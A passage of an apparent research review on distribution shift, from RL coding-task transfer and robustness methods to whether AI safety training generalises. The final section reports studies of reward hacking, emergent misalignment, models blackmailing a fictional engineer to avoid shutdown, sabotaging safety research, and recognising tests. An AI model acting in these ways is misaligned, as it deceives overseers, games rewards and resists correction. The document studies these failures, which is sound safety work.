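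Wang and colleagues tested the consistency of their combined method by having language models judge 100 attempts five times each. GPT-5.1's verdicts varied on 9.2% of the attempts, compared with 18.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for an open Qwen model. This does not measure accuracy, because a judge that an agent fooled the same way all five times would count as consistent. None of these projects reports how often its trained agents earned a reward without completing the task.

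### Expert-built coding tasks

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had experts write the tasks instead of generating them. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used 1,700 of these tasks to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly released model with about a trillion weights. In 1,000 of the tasks, the agent had to change a real software project, and in the other 700 it had to produce a specified result in a command-line environment.

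The reward was the share of hidden checks that the agent's work passed. In the software projects, the reward fell to zero if the agent broke any existing feature covered by the tests. As in Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment, partial credit lets a model learn from tasks on which no attempt fully succeeds. This matters for hard tasks. If each attempt has a 5% chance of complete success and the model gets eight attempts per task, all eight would fall short of complete success 66% of the time.

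The trained model scored higher on all six outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing problems in software projects) | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (adding features to software projects) | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 (harder command-line tasks) | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
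| Terminal-Bench 4 (a revision of version 3) | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (building complete systems) | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Several of these tests are small, and the trained model's scores come from a single run on each. On Terminal-Bench 3 the model went from solving one task to about nine, and on SWE-Marathon from one to five. Chance could easily explain the SWE-Marathon result alone, but is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Mehta and colleagues pooled the benchmarks, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one, and found a significant improvement (p < 0.001). The improvement was still significant on the benchmarks released after they had collected the training tasks (p = 0.004), but they trained the model only once.

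Two of the "before" scores come from public leaderboards. On DeepSWE, using the leaderboard score makes the gain look smaller, because the original model scored only 26.5% in the researchers' own test. The researchers did not run the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so differences in the test set-up could explain part of the gain on that benchmark.

Mehta and colleagues argue that training mainly taught the model how to finish work, rather than new knowledge about software. On DeepSWE, the original model's typical failed attempt already passed 86% of the checks for the requested feature. Comparing the two models' attempts, the researchers found four recurring faults in the original's work: it missed requirements, tested only the cases its code already handled, broke existing features, and relied on unchecked assumptions. The trained model avoided these faults and took fewer steps, with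 the median on DeepSWE falling from 150 to 98.

This account fits the reward, which directly penalised missed requirements and broken features. But the researchers read only pairs of attempts in which the original model failed and the trained one succeeded, so the trained model was bound to look more careful. Reading attempts at tasks that both models failed would show whether the new habits appear more widely.

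The study is also weak evidence that expert-built tasks are better than generated ones. It did not train Kimi on generated tasks for comparison, and Kimi is far larger than the models in the other projects. All three authors work for Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that expert-built data is valuable.

Mehta and colleagues also cite earlier work from their group that tested transfer across a wider gap between training and test tasks. In one study, training in a simulated enterprise improved success rates on tasks outside the training distribution. In another, a model trained on long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering, improved from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. That gain is unlikely to come from knowledge of programming, so it supports the idea that general working habits can transfer. However, this result also comes from the company that sells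 the data.

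## Which methods make models more robust to shift?

The most consistent gains come from starting with a broadly pretrained model and limiting how much fine-tuning changes it. Training objectives designed for distribution shift often do no better than empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method of minimising average loss. These objectives help more when developers can identify in advance which groups of examples a model is likely to get wrong.

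### Minimising the worst group's loss

Average loss can fall while a model gets worse on a small group. Suppose 90% of the training examples belong to group A and 10% to group B:

| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.23 | 1.40 |

ERM selects model 2, although its loss on group B is almost three times as high. This can happen even when the groups are the same size. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a model with 30% error in every domain to one with 0% error in half the domains and 50% in the others. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%.

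Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average with the maximum:

minimise over θ: the largest, over all groups g, of (average loss of model θ on group g)

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest current loss. Importance weighting also reweights examples, but it requires knowing the target distribution, whereas group DRO assumes only that the target is some mixture of the training groups. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it does not protect against poor performance on a group missing from the training data.

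In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. They also trained models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few of the men are blond.

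With standard settings, group DRO and ERM both reached 41.1% accuracy on CelebA's worst group. The network had fitted every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the highest group loss was no more informative than the average. When the researchers stopped training early, group DRO reached 88.3% on CelebA's worst group. On Waterbirds' worst group it reached 86.0%, compared with 60.0% for fully trained ERM. Average accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower than with fully trained ERM on both datasets.

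Small groups remain a problem because a network can do well on a few training examples without learning a rule that works on new ones. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding a penalty of C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, so that training gives small groups more weight.

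### Looking for rules that hold in every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses domain labels to look for features whose relation to the label does not change. If φ turns an input into features and w is a linear classifier that reads them, the objective is

minimise over φ and w: the sum of the losses in all training domains

subject to: w is the best linear classifier on φ in every one of those domains

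Suppose a core feature matches the label 90% of the time in two domains, while a shortcut matches it 98% of the time in one and 80% in the other. The best classifier gives the core feature a log-odds weight of 2.2 in both domains, but the shortcut a weight of 3.9 in the first and 1.4 in the second. No single classifier that uses both features is the best in both domains, so IRM's representation φ has to leave the shortcut out. If the shortcut were equally reliable in both domains, IRM would not require φ to drop it.

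Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) works only if developers can find the right training settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared it with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on coloured digits, where the link between colour and label differs between domains. When they chose the settings using labelled data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. With held-out data from the training domains instead, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, so a developer without target labels would have missed the gain. Over all seven DomainBed datasets, with settings chosen on the training domains, IRM averaged 66.0% and ERM 67.0%.

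### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and it scored 73.8% on the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. It could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

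Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns features into class scores.
3. Train a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

The method assumes that the network has learned the core feature and that the developer has a balanced dataset. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets. The MultiNLI task is to judge how two sentences are related, and models can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions, for example, a religion.

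| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

Last-layer retraining roughly matches group DRO and needs group labels only for the small balanced set. However, ERM had no group labels, so part of the gain over ERM comes from the labels themselves.

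A retrained last layer can't use features that the network never learned well. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to reduce texture bias by retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted pictures. The share of answers that followed shape rose from 21% to 34%, whereas training the whole network on repainted pictures gives 81%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

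### Aligning features across domains

With unlabelled data from the target, a developer can try to make the two domains look the same to the classifier. Tamang and colleagues describe reducing the difference between domains as central to domain adaptation. Feature alignment does this by adding a term to the loss:

minimise: (loss on labelled source data) + μ × (distance between source features and target features)

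where μ sets the strength of the alignment. CORAL measures the distance by comparing the means and covariances of the features. DANN trains a second network to tell the domains apart from their features, and trains the main network to make that impossible.

Alignment reduces the term for the difference between domains in the Ben-David bound, but it does not control λ, the lowest combined error a single classifier can achieve on the two domains. For example, a network could match the domains perfectly by giving real cats the features of rendered dogs, and real dogs the features of rendered cats.

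Alignment also fails when class proportions differ. Suppose half the rendered pictures show cats and half show dogs, while 90% of the real ones show cats. If the features match exactly, a classifier that is perfect on rendered pictures will answer "cat" for half of the real pictures. At least 40% of the real pictures are therefore cats that it labels as dogs. Better alignment can't fix this, because the alignment causes the errors. A developer who knows the real proportions can reweight the rendered pictures before aligning the features.

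Unlabelled target data can still help, as it did for the adaptation method in Tang and Jia's comparison. Without target data, developers can only align the training domains with one another, which helps much less. In DomainBed, CORAL averaged 67.2% and DANN 66.4%, compared with 67.0% for ERM. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that forcing a model such as CLIP to ignore differences between domains may make it forget what it learned in pretraining.

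### Self-training and wrong early labels

In self-training, a model trained on source data labels the target data. The developer keeps the labels in which the model is most confident, trains it on them together with the source data, and repeats. This assumes that confident labels are mostly right and that the remaining errors don't follow a pattern. A similar method worked for Yang and colleagues' depth networks.

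Wrong early labels can reinforce a shortcut. In the earlier example, the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut becomes uninformative after the shift. The two then disagree in half of all cases. When they do, the classifier follows the shortcut with 84% confidence but is right only 10% of the time. If the developer keeps every label above 80% confidence, half of the new training labels will be wrong.

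A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. At 95%, the developer would keep only the examples on which the features agree, and 90% of those labels would be correct. But the shortcut would match the assigned label in all of them, so further training would not penalise the model for using it, even though the true labels in the target data no longer depend on the shortcut.

### Test-time adaptation

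Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use, without labels. TPT, an early method for CLIP, makes altered copies of each test image, keeps those on which the model is most confident, and adjusts the text prompt to make the average prediction across them more confident. Like self-training, it relies on confidence being a sign of correctness.

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 such methods under the same conditions. On ten specialised datasets, such as aircraft and flowers, TPT raised the accuracy of a version of CLIP from 55.8% to 57.8%. Six later methods in the comparison also treat each picture separately, and none of them did better. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, TPT raised accuracy from 40.7% to 43.8%. The best result, 44.9%, came from a method that also stores information from earlier test pictures.

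The results were less consistent for SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss. The best method raised accuracy on the shifted ImageNet sets from 67.3% to 72.4%. But on the specialised datasets, six of the seven methods tested made SigLIP worse. Sheng and colleagues also found that higher accuracy often came with lower trustworthiness, which they assessed with measures such as calibration and robustness.

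Real test data can also break the assumptions behind these methods. Some are designed for batches that contain every class, but a wildlife camera may record only deer for a whole night. Such a method may then label some of the deer as other species. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) varied the number of classes in each batch and fed related pictures together. They found that existing methods systematically reduced the original model's robustness under these conditions.

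### Augmentation and broader pretraining

Data augmentation, such as random cropping or recolouring, needs no data from the target domain, but the developer has to guess what will change. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as removing features, because a network trained on objects in random colours can't rely on colour. Domain randomisation applies the same idea to a simulator's settings, and varied training environments may do something similar for language models.

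Kirichenko and colleagues report that training a ResNet-50 on repainted ImageNet pictures as well as ordinary ones raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 23.8% to 27.6%, and on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted pictures, from 39.8% to 45.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 76.0% to 74.6%.

Broader pretraining often helps much more, although some of the gain comes from the model having already seen the target domain during pretraining. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scores 97.0% on PACS without training on that dataset. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, found that a fine-tuned OpenCLIP model's success on a picture depended heavily on how closely the model had matched the picture to its label before fine-tuning. The closeness of that match predicted accuracy better than whether the pretraining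 data contained a similar picture.

### Why fine-tuning can lower robustness

Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on the training distribution, but it can make a pretrained model less accurate on other distributions. In Teterwak and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on three of PACS's four domains lowered OpenCLIP's average accuracy on the fourth from 97.0% to 85.2%. On photographs from wildlife cameras not used in training, where the original model did poorly, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 33.2% to 39.0%.

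One cause is that fine-tuning changes features only as far as the training data requires. Suppose a pretrained network computes a single feature, h = a·x₁ + b·x₂, with a = b = 1. A new last layer multiplies h by v, and the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. x₂ is zero in all the training examples.

If the developer trains only the last layer, v rises to 2 and the network is right for every input. If the developer trains everything, starting with v at 0.5, both v and a change. But b stays at 1, because x₂ is always zero in the training data and so b has no effect on the loss. With very small steps, training ends with v at about 1.29 and a at about 1.55. Their product is 2, so the network makes no errors on the training data. Its output is 2x₁ + 1.29x₂, which is wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero.

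Full fine-tuning gains nothing in this example because the pretrained feature was already perfect. When the features are imperfect, changing them can raise accuracy on the training distribution while causing the same kind of damage outside it.

LP-FT trains the last layer first and then the whole network. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) describes it as a way to reduce distortion of the pretrained features. Once the last layer fits those features, there is less error left to correct, so training the whole network should change them less.

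Fine-tuning can also help. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average of 70.3% for CLIP without fine-tuning and 74.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, on the same five datasets that Teterwak and colleagues used. The two studies' results probably differ because they used different training settings or starting models.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

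A simple way to keep some of the original model's robustness is to average its weights with those of the fine-tuned model. This method, WiSE-FT, comes from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021):

new weights = (1 − α) × (original weights) + α × (fine-tuned weights)

where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than the original. If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the two models' outputs. There is no such guarantee for deeper layers, but in practice accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The original model tends to do better under shift and the fine-tuned one on the training distribution, and a point between them can keep much of both advantages.

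The method assumes that the original model is already useful on the target. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) tested the method with α = 0.5. Averaging improved every baseline on DomainNet, a dataset that includes photographs and sketches, where CLIP does well without fine-tuning. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, where CLIP does poorly, the fine-tuned models did better without averaging.

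Developers can also average several models fine-tuned with different settings, which *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes as a way to improve robustness without extra computation at inference. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a single fine-tuned model. Its method rescales parts of the change that fine-tuning made, without using any data. This improved a CLIP model's accuracy on the training distribution and on five shifted test sets.

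Weight averaging can also help language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that averaging raised the chance of solving a contest problem in at least one of several attempts. The aim was to restore variety in the model's answers, so this is only indirect evidence about distribution shift.

### Does the DomainBed result still hold?

In the 2020 DomainBed comparison, none of the eight specialised methods beat the average accuracy of standard training (ERM) by more than one percentage point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, trying 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeating the whole study three times. The result held under all three rules they used to choose the settings. They ran the study before most researchers in this field used models such as CLIP.

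On DomainBed, group DRO averaged 65.5% accuracy, below ERM, despite its large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA. The results differ because group DRO assumes that the test data is a mixture of the training groups, while DomainBed tests on a domain that is missing from the training data. Cartoons, for example, are not a mixture of photographs, paintings and sketches.

Teterwak and colleagues repeated the comparison with OpenCLIP on five of the datasets. They also split the test pictures by how well the original model had matched each one with its label. The figures are average accuracies:

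| Method | All pictures | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL (feature alignment) | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| LP-FT (last layer first) | 66.3% | 72.0% | 47.7% |
| MPA (averaging weights over a training run) | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO (keeping features close to the original) | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% |
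| CLIPood (averaging with the original weights, plus a text-based loss) | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CORAL still did no better than ERM. Methods that average weights or keep the model close to the original did much better, so the claim that no method beats ERM no longer holds for models like OpenCLIP. The size of the gain is less certain, because Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings instead of searching equally for all of them, and ERM may have done badly because of poor settings.

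The study concludes that current methods mainly exploit pretraining and fail to learn new features that generalise. The low scores on poorly matched pictures support this, but those pictures are also harder. Objects in them tend to be smaller, and even training on the test domain gave only 75.8%. CLIPood still beat ERM by 10 points on these pictures.

Other re-tests had mixed results. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) compared earlier methods with a baseline that trains only a linear classifier on the pretrained features. With strong pretrained models, the earlier methods' advantage often shrank to nearly zero or became negative. The paper also reports steady gains for its own new method, but other researchers would need to confirm them. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) found that giving a classifier information about each picture's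 domain helped medium-sized models but made little difference for the largest. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) calls the PACS dataset nearly saturated, meaning that methods have little room left to improve on it.

Two recent comparisons used data other than single images, and networks smaller or less broadly pretrained than CLIP. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no training objective that significantly beat ERM, and several that did significantly worse in one of its two settings. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound and other signals, and described the gains over ERM as marginal.

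That description fits its sentiment task, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but not motor-fault diagnosis, where the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. No method was reliably better across tasks, though. One method led in several comparisons on kitchen videos but came last on motor faults, slightly below ERM. A developer choosing from published rankings could therefore easily pick a method that doesn't suit the task.

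### Choosing a method

With no target data, the first step is to test a broadly pretrained model as it is, then with a new last layer, and only then with full fine-tuning. If the pretrained model does reasonably well on data like the target, averaging its weights with the fine-tuned ones is a next step that takes little compute. Augmentation is worth adding for changes the developer can name, such as different lighting. Group DRO suits a different problem, in which the training data includes every important group but some groups are rare.

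Developers still need a way to choose settings such as α. They can hold out an entire training domain, which imitates the shift to a new one, but in DomainBed this worked less well than holding out examples from all the training domains. ERM averaged 63.8% with the first method and 67.0% with the second, though most of that difference came from the coloured digits.

Before any further training, the developer can use unlabelled target data to look for problems. Baek and colleagues suggest checking whether agreement between pairs of networks on the target data is linearly related to their agreement on the source data. The developer can also check whether the predicted class proportions are plausible. Self-training is reasonable if the model already classifies most target examples correctly and its errors seem unrelated to one another. It is risky if the model may rely on a shortcut that fails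 on the target data, because the model can then be confident and wrong on many examples at once. A small labelled sample is the only direct check on whether adaptation has helped.

Even a few labelled target examples allow much better decisions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone who wants to classify cartoons would normally label a small set of cartoons. With 100 labelled examples and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 8 points. That is precise enough to detect a serious failure, but not to choose between two methods that differ by 2 points. If there are also enough examples to train on, retraining the last layer is a good first choice because it changes few weights. Examples used for retraining can't also be used for testing, so the developer should set some aside beforehand.

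## Does safety training hold in situations it did not cover?

Safety training often carries over only partly to new situations. Language models that refuse a harmful request in conversation sometimes carry it out when they can use software tools. A small amount of further training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, be honest and respect the limits its developer sets. Developers train and test this behaviour on written or simulated scenarios, which make up the distribution Q. Users then bring situations those scenarios did not cover, which belong to P. Researchers call a model misaligned if it acts on aims its developer did not intend.

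### Losing a skill or pursuing the wrong goal

Under distribution shift, a model can lose a capability, as when a classifier can't recognise sketches, or an agent can keep its capabilities but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure goal misgeneralisation and demonstrate it with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward.

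During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but it usually ignored the coin. "Go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not determine which goal the agent learned, which is a form of underspecification.

The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through the test levels. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of the path averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over arbitrary policies. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

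p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The behaviour then looks goal-directed, but towards a different goal. Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only for a small grid world. In CoinRun, they inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Other tasks needed more variety. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese's positions in training covered quite a large region.

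### Emergent misalignment

Language models can also learn something much broader than the task they train on. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including ones about harming people and taking over the world. A copy trained on secure code did not. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

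The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions its researchers picked out afterwards as interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Other teams have reproduced the effect with different training data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused misalignment, and the matching sets of good advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model.

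Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly released models, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the other 12 did in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. Smaller models can also become misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% for copies trained on harmless answers. These rates come from only eight questions.

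One explanation is that narrow training activates a character the model already learned to imitate in pretraining. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter and colleagues found features with similar effects in their four models. Randomly chosen features almost never caused coherent misaligned answers.

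Schreiber and Goldstein instead emphasise overtraining. Their models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping early kept an average of 93% of the coding skill without a statistically detectable loss of alignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found that no strong run stayed better aligned than others that fitted the training data equally well. The two studies measured learning differently, so they don't settle whether developers can reliably avoid the effect. Overtraining is compatible with the persona explanation, because overtraining concerns when the change happens and the persona explanation concerns what changes.

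The form of the data matters as well as its subject. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Narrow synthetic data can therefore have broad, unintended effects on a model's behaviour.

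### Misalignment from reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can check it. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models learned to do this in coding environments, then went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the broader effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 coding problems, made the test cases incorrect and hinted at ways to cheat. Models that learned to cheat also did worse on unrelated evaluations, such as whether they would blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models trained on a version of the environment without the loopholes did not get worse.

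Inoculation prompting, which here meant adding a sentence to the training prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable, largely prevented broader misalignment, although the models still cheated. This suggests that the misalignment depends on what the cheating implies about the model's role as well as on the cheating itself. The evidence is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication in which such prompts had no measurable benefit, and Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception without causing broad misalignment.

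### From conversation to action

Safety training based on conversations can fail to carry over when models use tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, while the blackmail test had the model act on its own with access to email. The researchers concluded that the training had not covered such situations, so the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

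They then added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the reinforcement learning conversations. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present. Scores on the blackmail test and similar tests still improved slightly but significantly faster. The gap therefore seems to come partly from the narrow format of the training data.

Tests of refusal show that safe behaviour in chat does not always carry over to tool use. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), six models sometimes refused a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway, including 219 times when the instructions stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat and tool use on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of its safety with tools. Some models acted unsafely with tools on up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

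The second study also looked for a cause inside the models. In four of the five, the internal signal that accompanies refusal in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. But restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, so a weak signal can't be the whole explanation. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusals do not always carry over to robot control either, though it used small samples and one wording per task.

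### Training for situations nobody wrote down

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. Their main score was the average rate of misaligned choices in three scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the results of fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on different data.

| Additional training data | Misaligned choices |
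|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that resist the temptation | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also reason about ethics | 3% |
| The same approach with 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice data looks much less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Training on it also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment on the audit. The audit is also the cleaner test, because the researchers tried many versions of the data while tracking results on the three scenarios.

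The quality of the answers mattered more than the advice format. For the final dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave. Without that last rewrite, the rate of misaligned choices was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

Another approach is to train on synthetic documents about how an AI should behave, instead of on example conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

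In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights. From the start of training, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents in which AIs behaved well in difficult situations. Each test question described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. The share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9% on questions whose situations appeared in the documents, and from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions with no matching documents.

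When both models had the same further training and a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on the documents chose the worse action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that the models did not just memorise particular situations. The shift was still modest, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-choice format. Choosing between two written actions is also much easier than noticing the right action during a long task.

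### When later training conflicts with the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that the effect of such documents can be fragile. They invented a task in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest option. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about following the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, much as seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level led to the same behaviour in CoinRun.

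When the charter and the cheaper ship later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheaper ship over the charter and repeated the experiment. This time, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In CoinRun, changing 2% of the levels had largely corrected the agent's goal. In both cases, a few examples that separated two possible goals had a disproportionately large influence.

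The documents also only partly taught rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. They raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described those rules without giving examples of their use.

Jose and Stastny found a more serious failure when they trained models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping for the same protection that inoculation prompting gives. The models expressed this view in interviews and defended it in debates, but after learning to cheat they became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Documents that linked reward hacking to new ethical views did influence later behaviour as intended. Jose and Stastny therefore suggest that documents create new associations more reliably than they override old ones.

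These results are compatible with the successes if documents mainly shape behaviour that later training leaves open. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Asking the model about its values would not reveal the problem, since Baines and colleagues' model still endorsed the charter in conversation after it had mostly stopped following it.

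### Can models tell a test from real use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, good test results may not predict its behaviour with users. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because the situation is a test, or badly because actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

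Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour as tests or real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions.

This result shows that the tests look artificial, but not that the model behaved differently for that reason. The classifier answered a direct question about each finished transcript. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations. A low rate of such mentions would not be reassuring, because, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes, a model may recognise a test without saying so.

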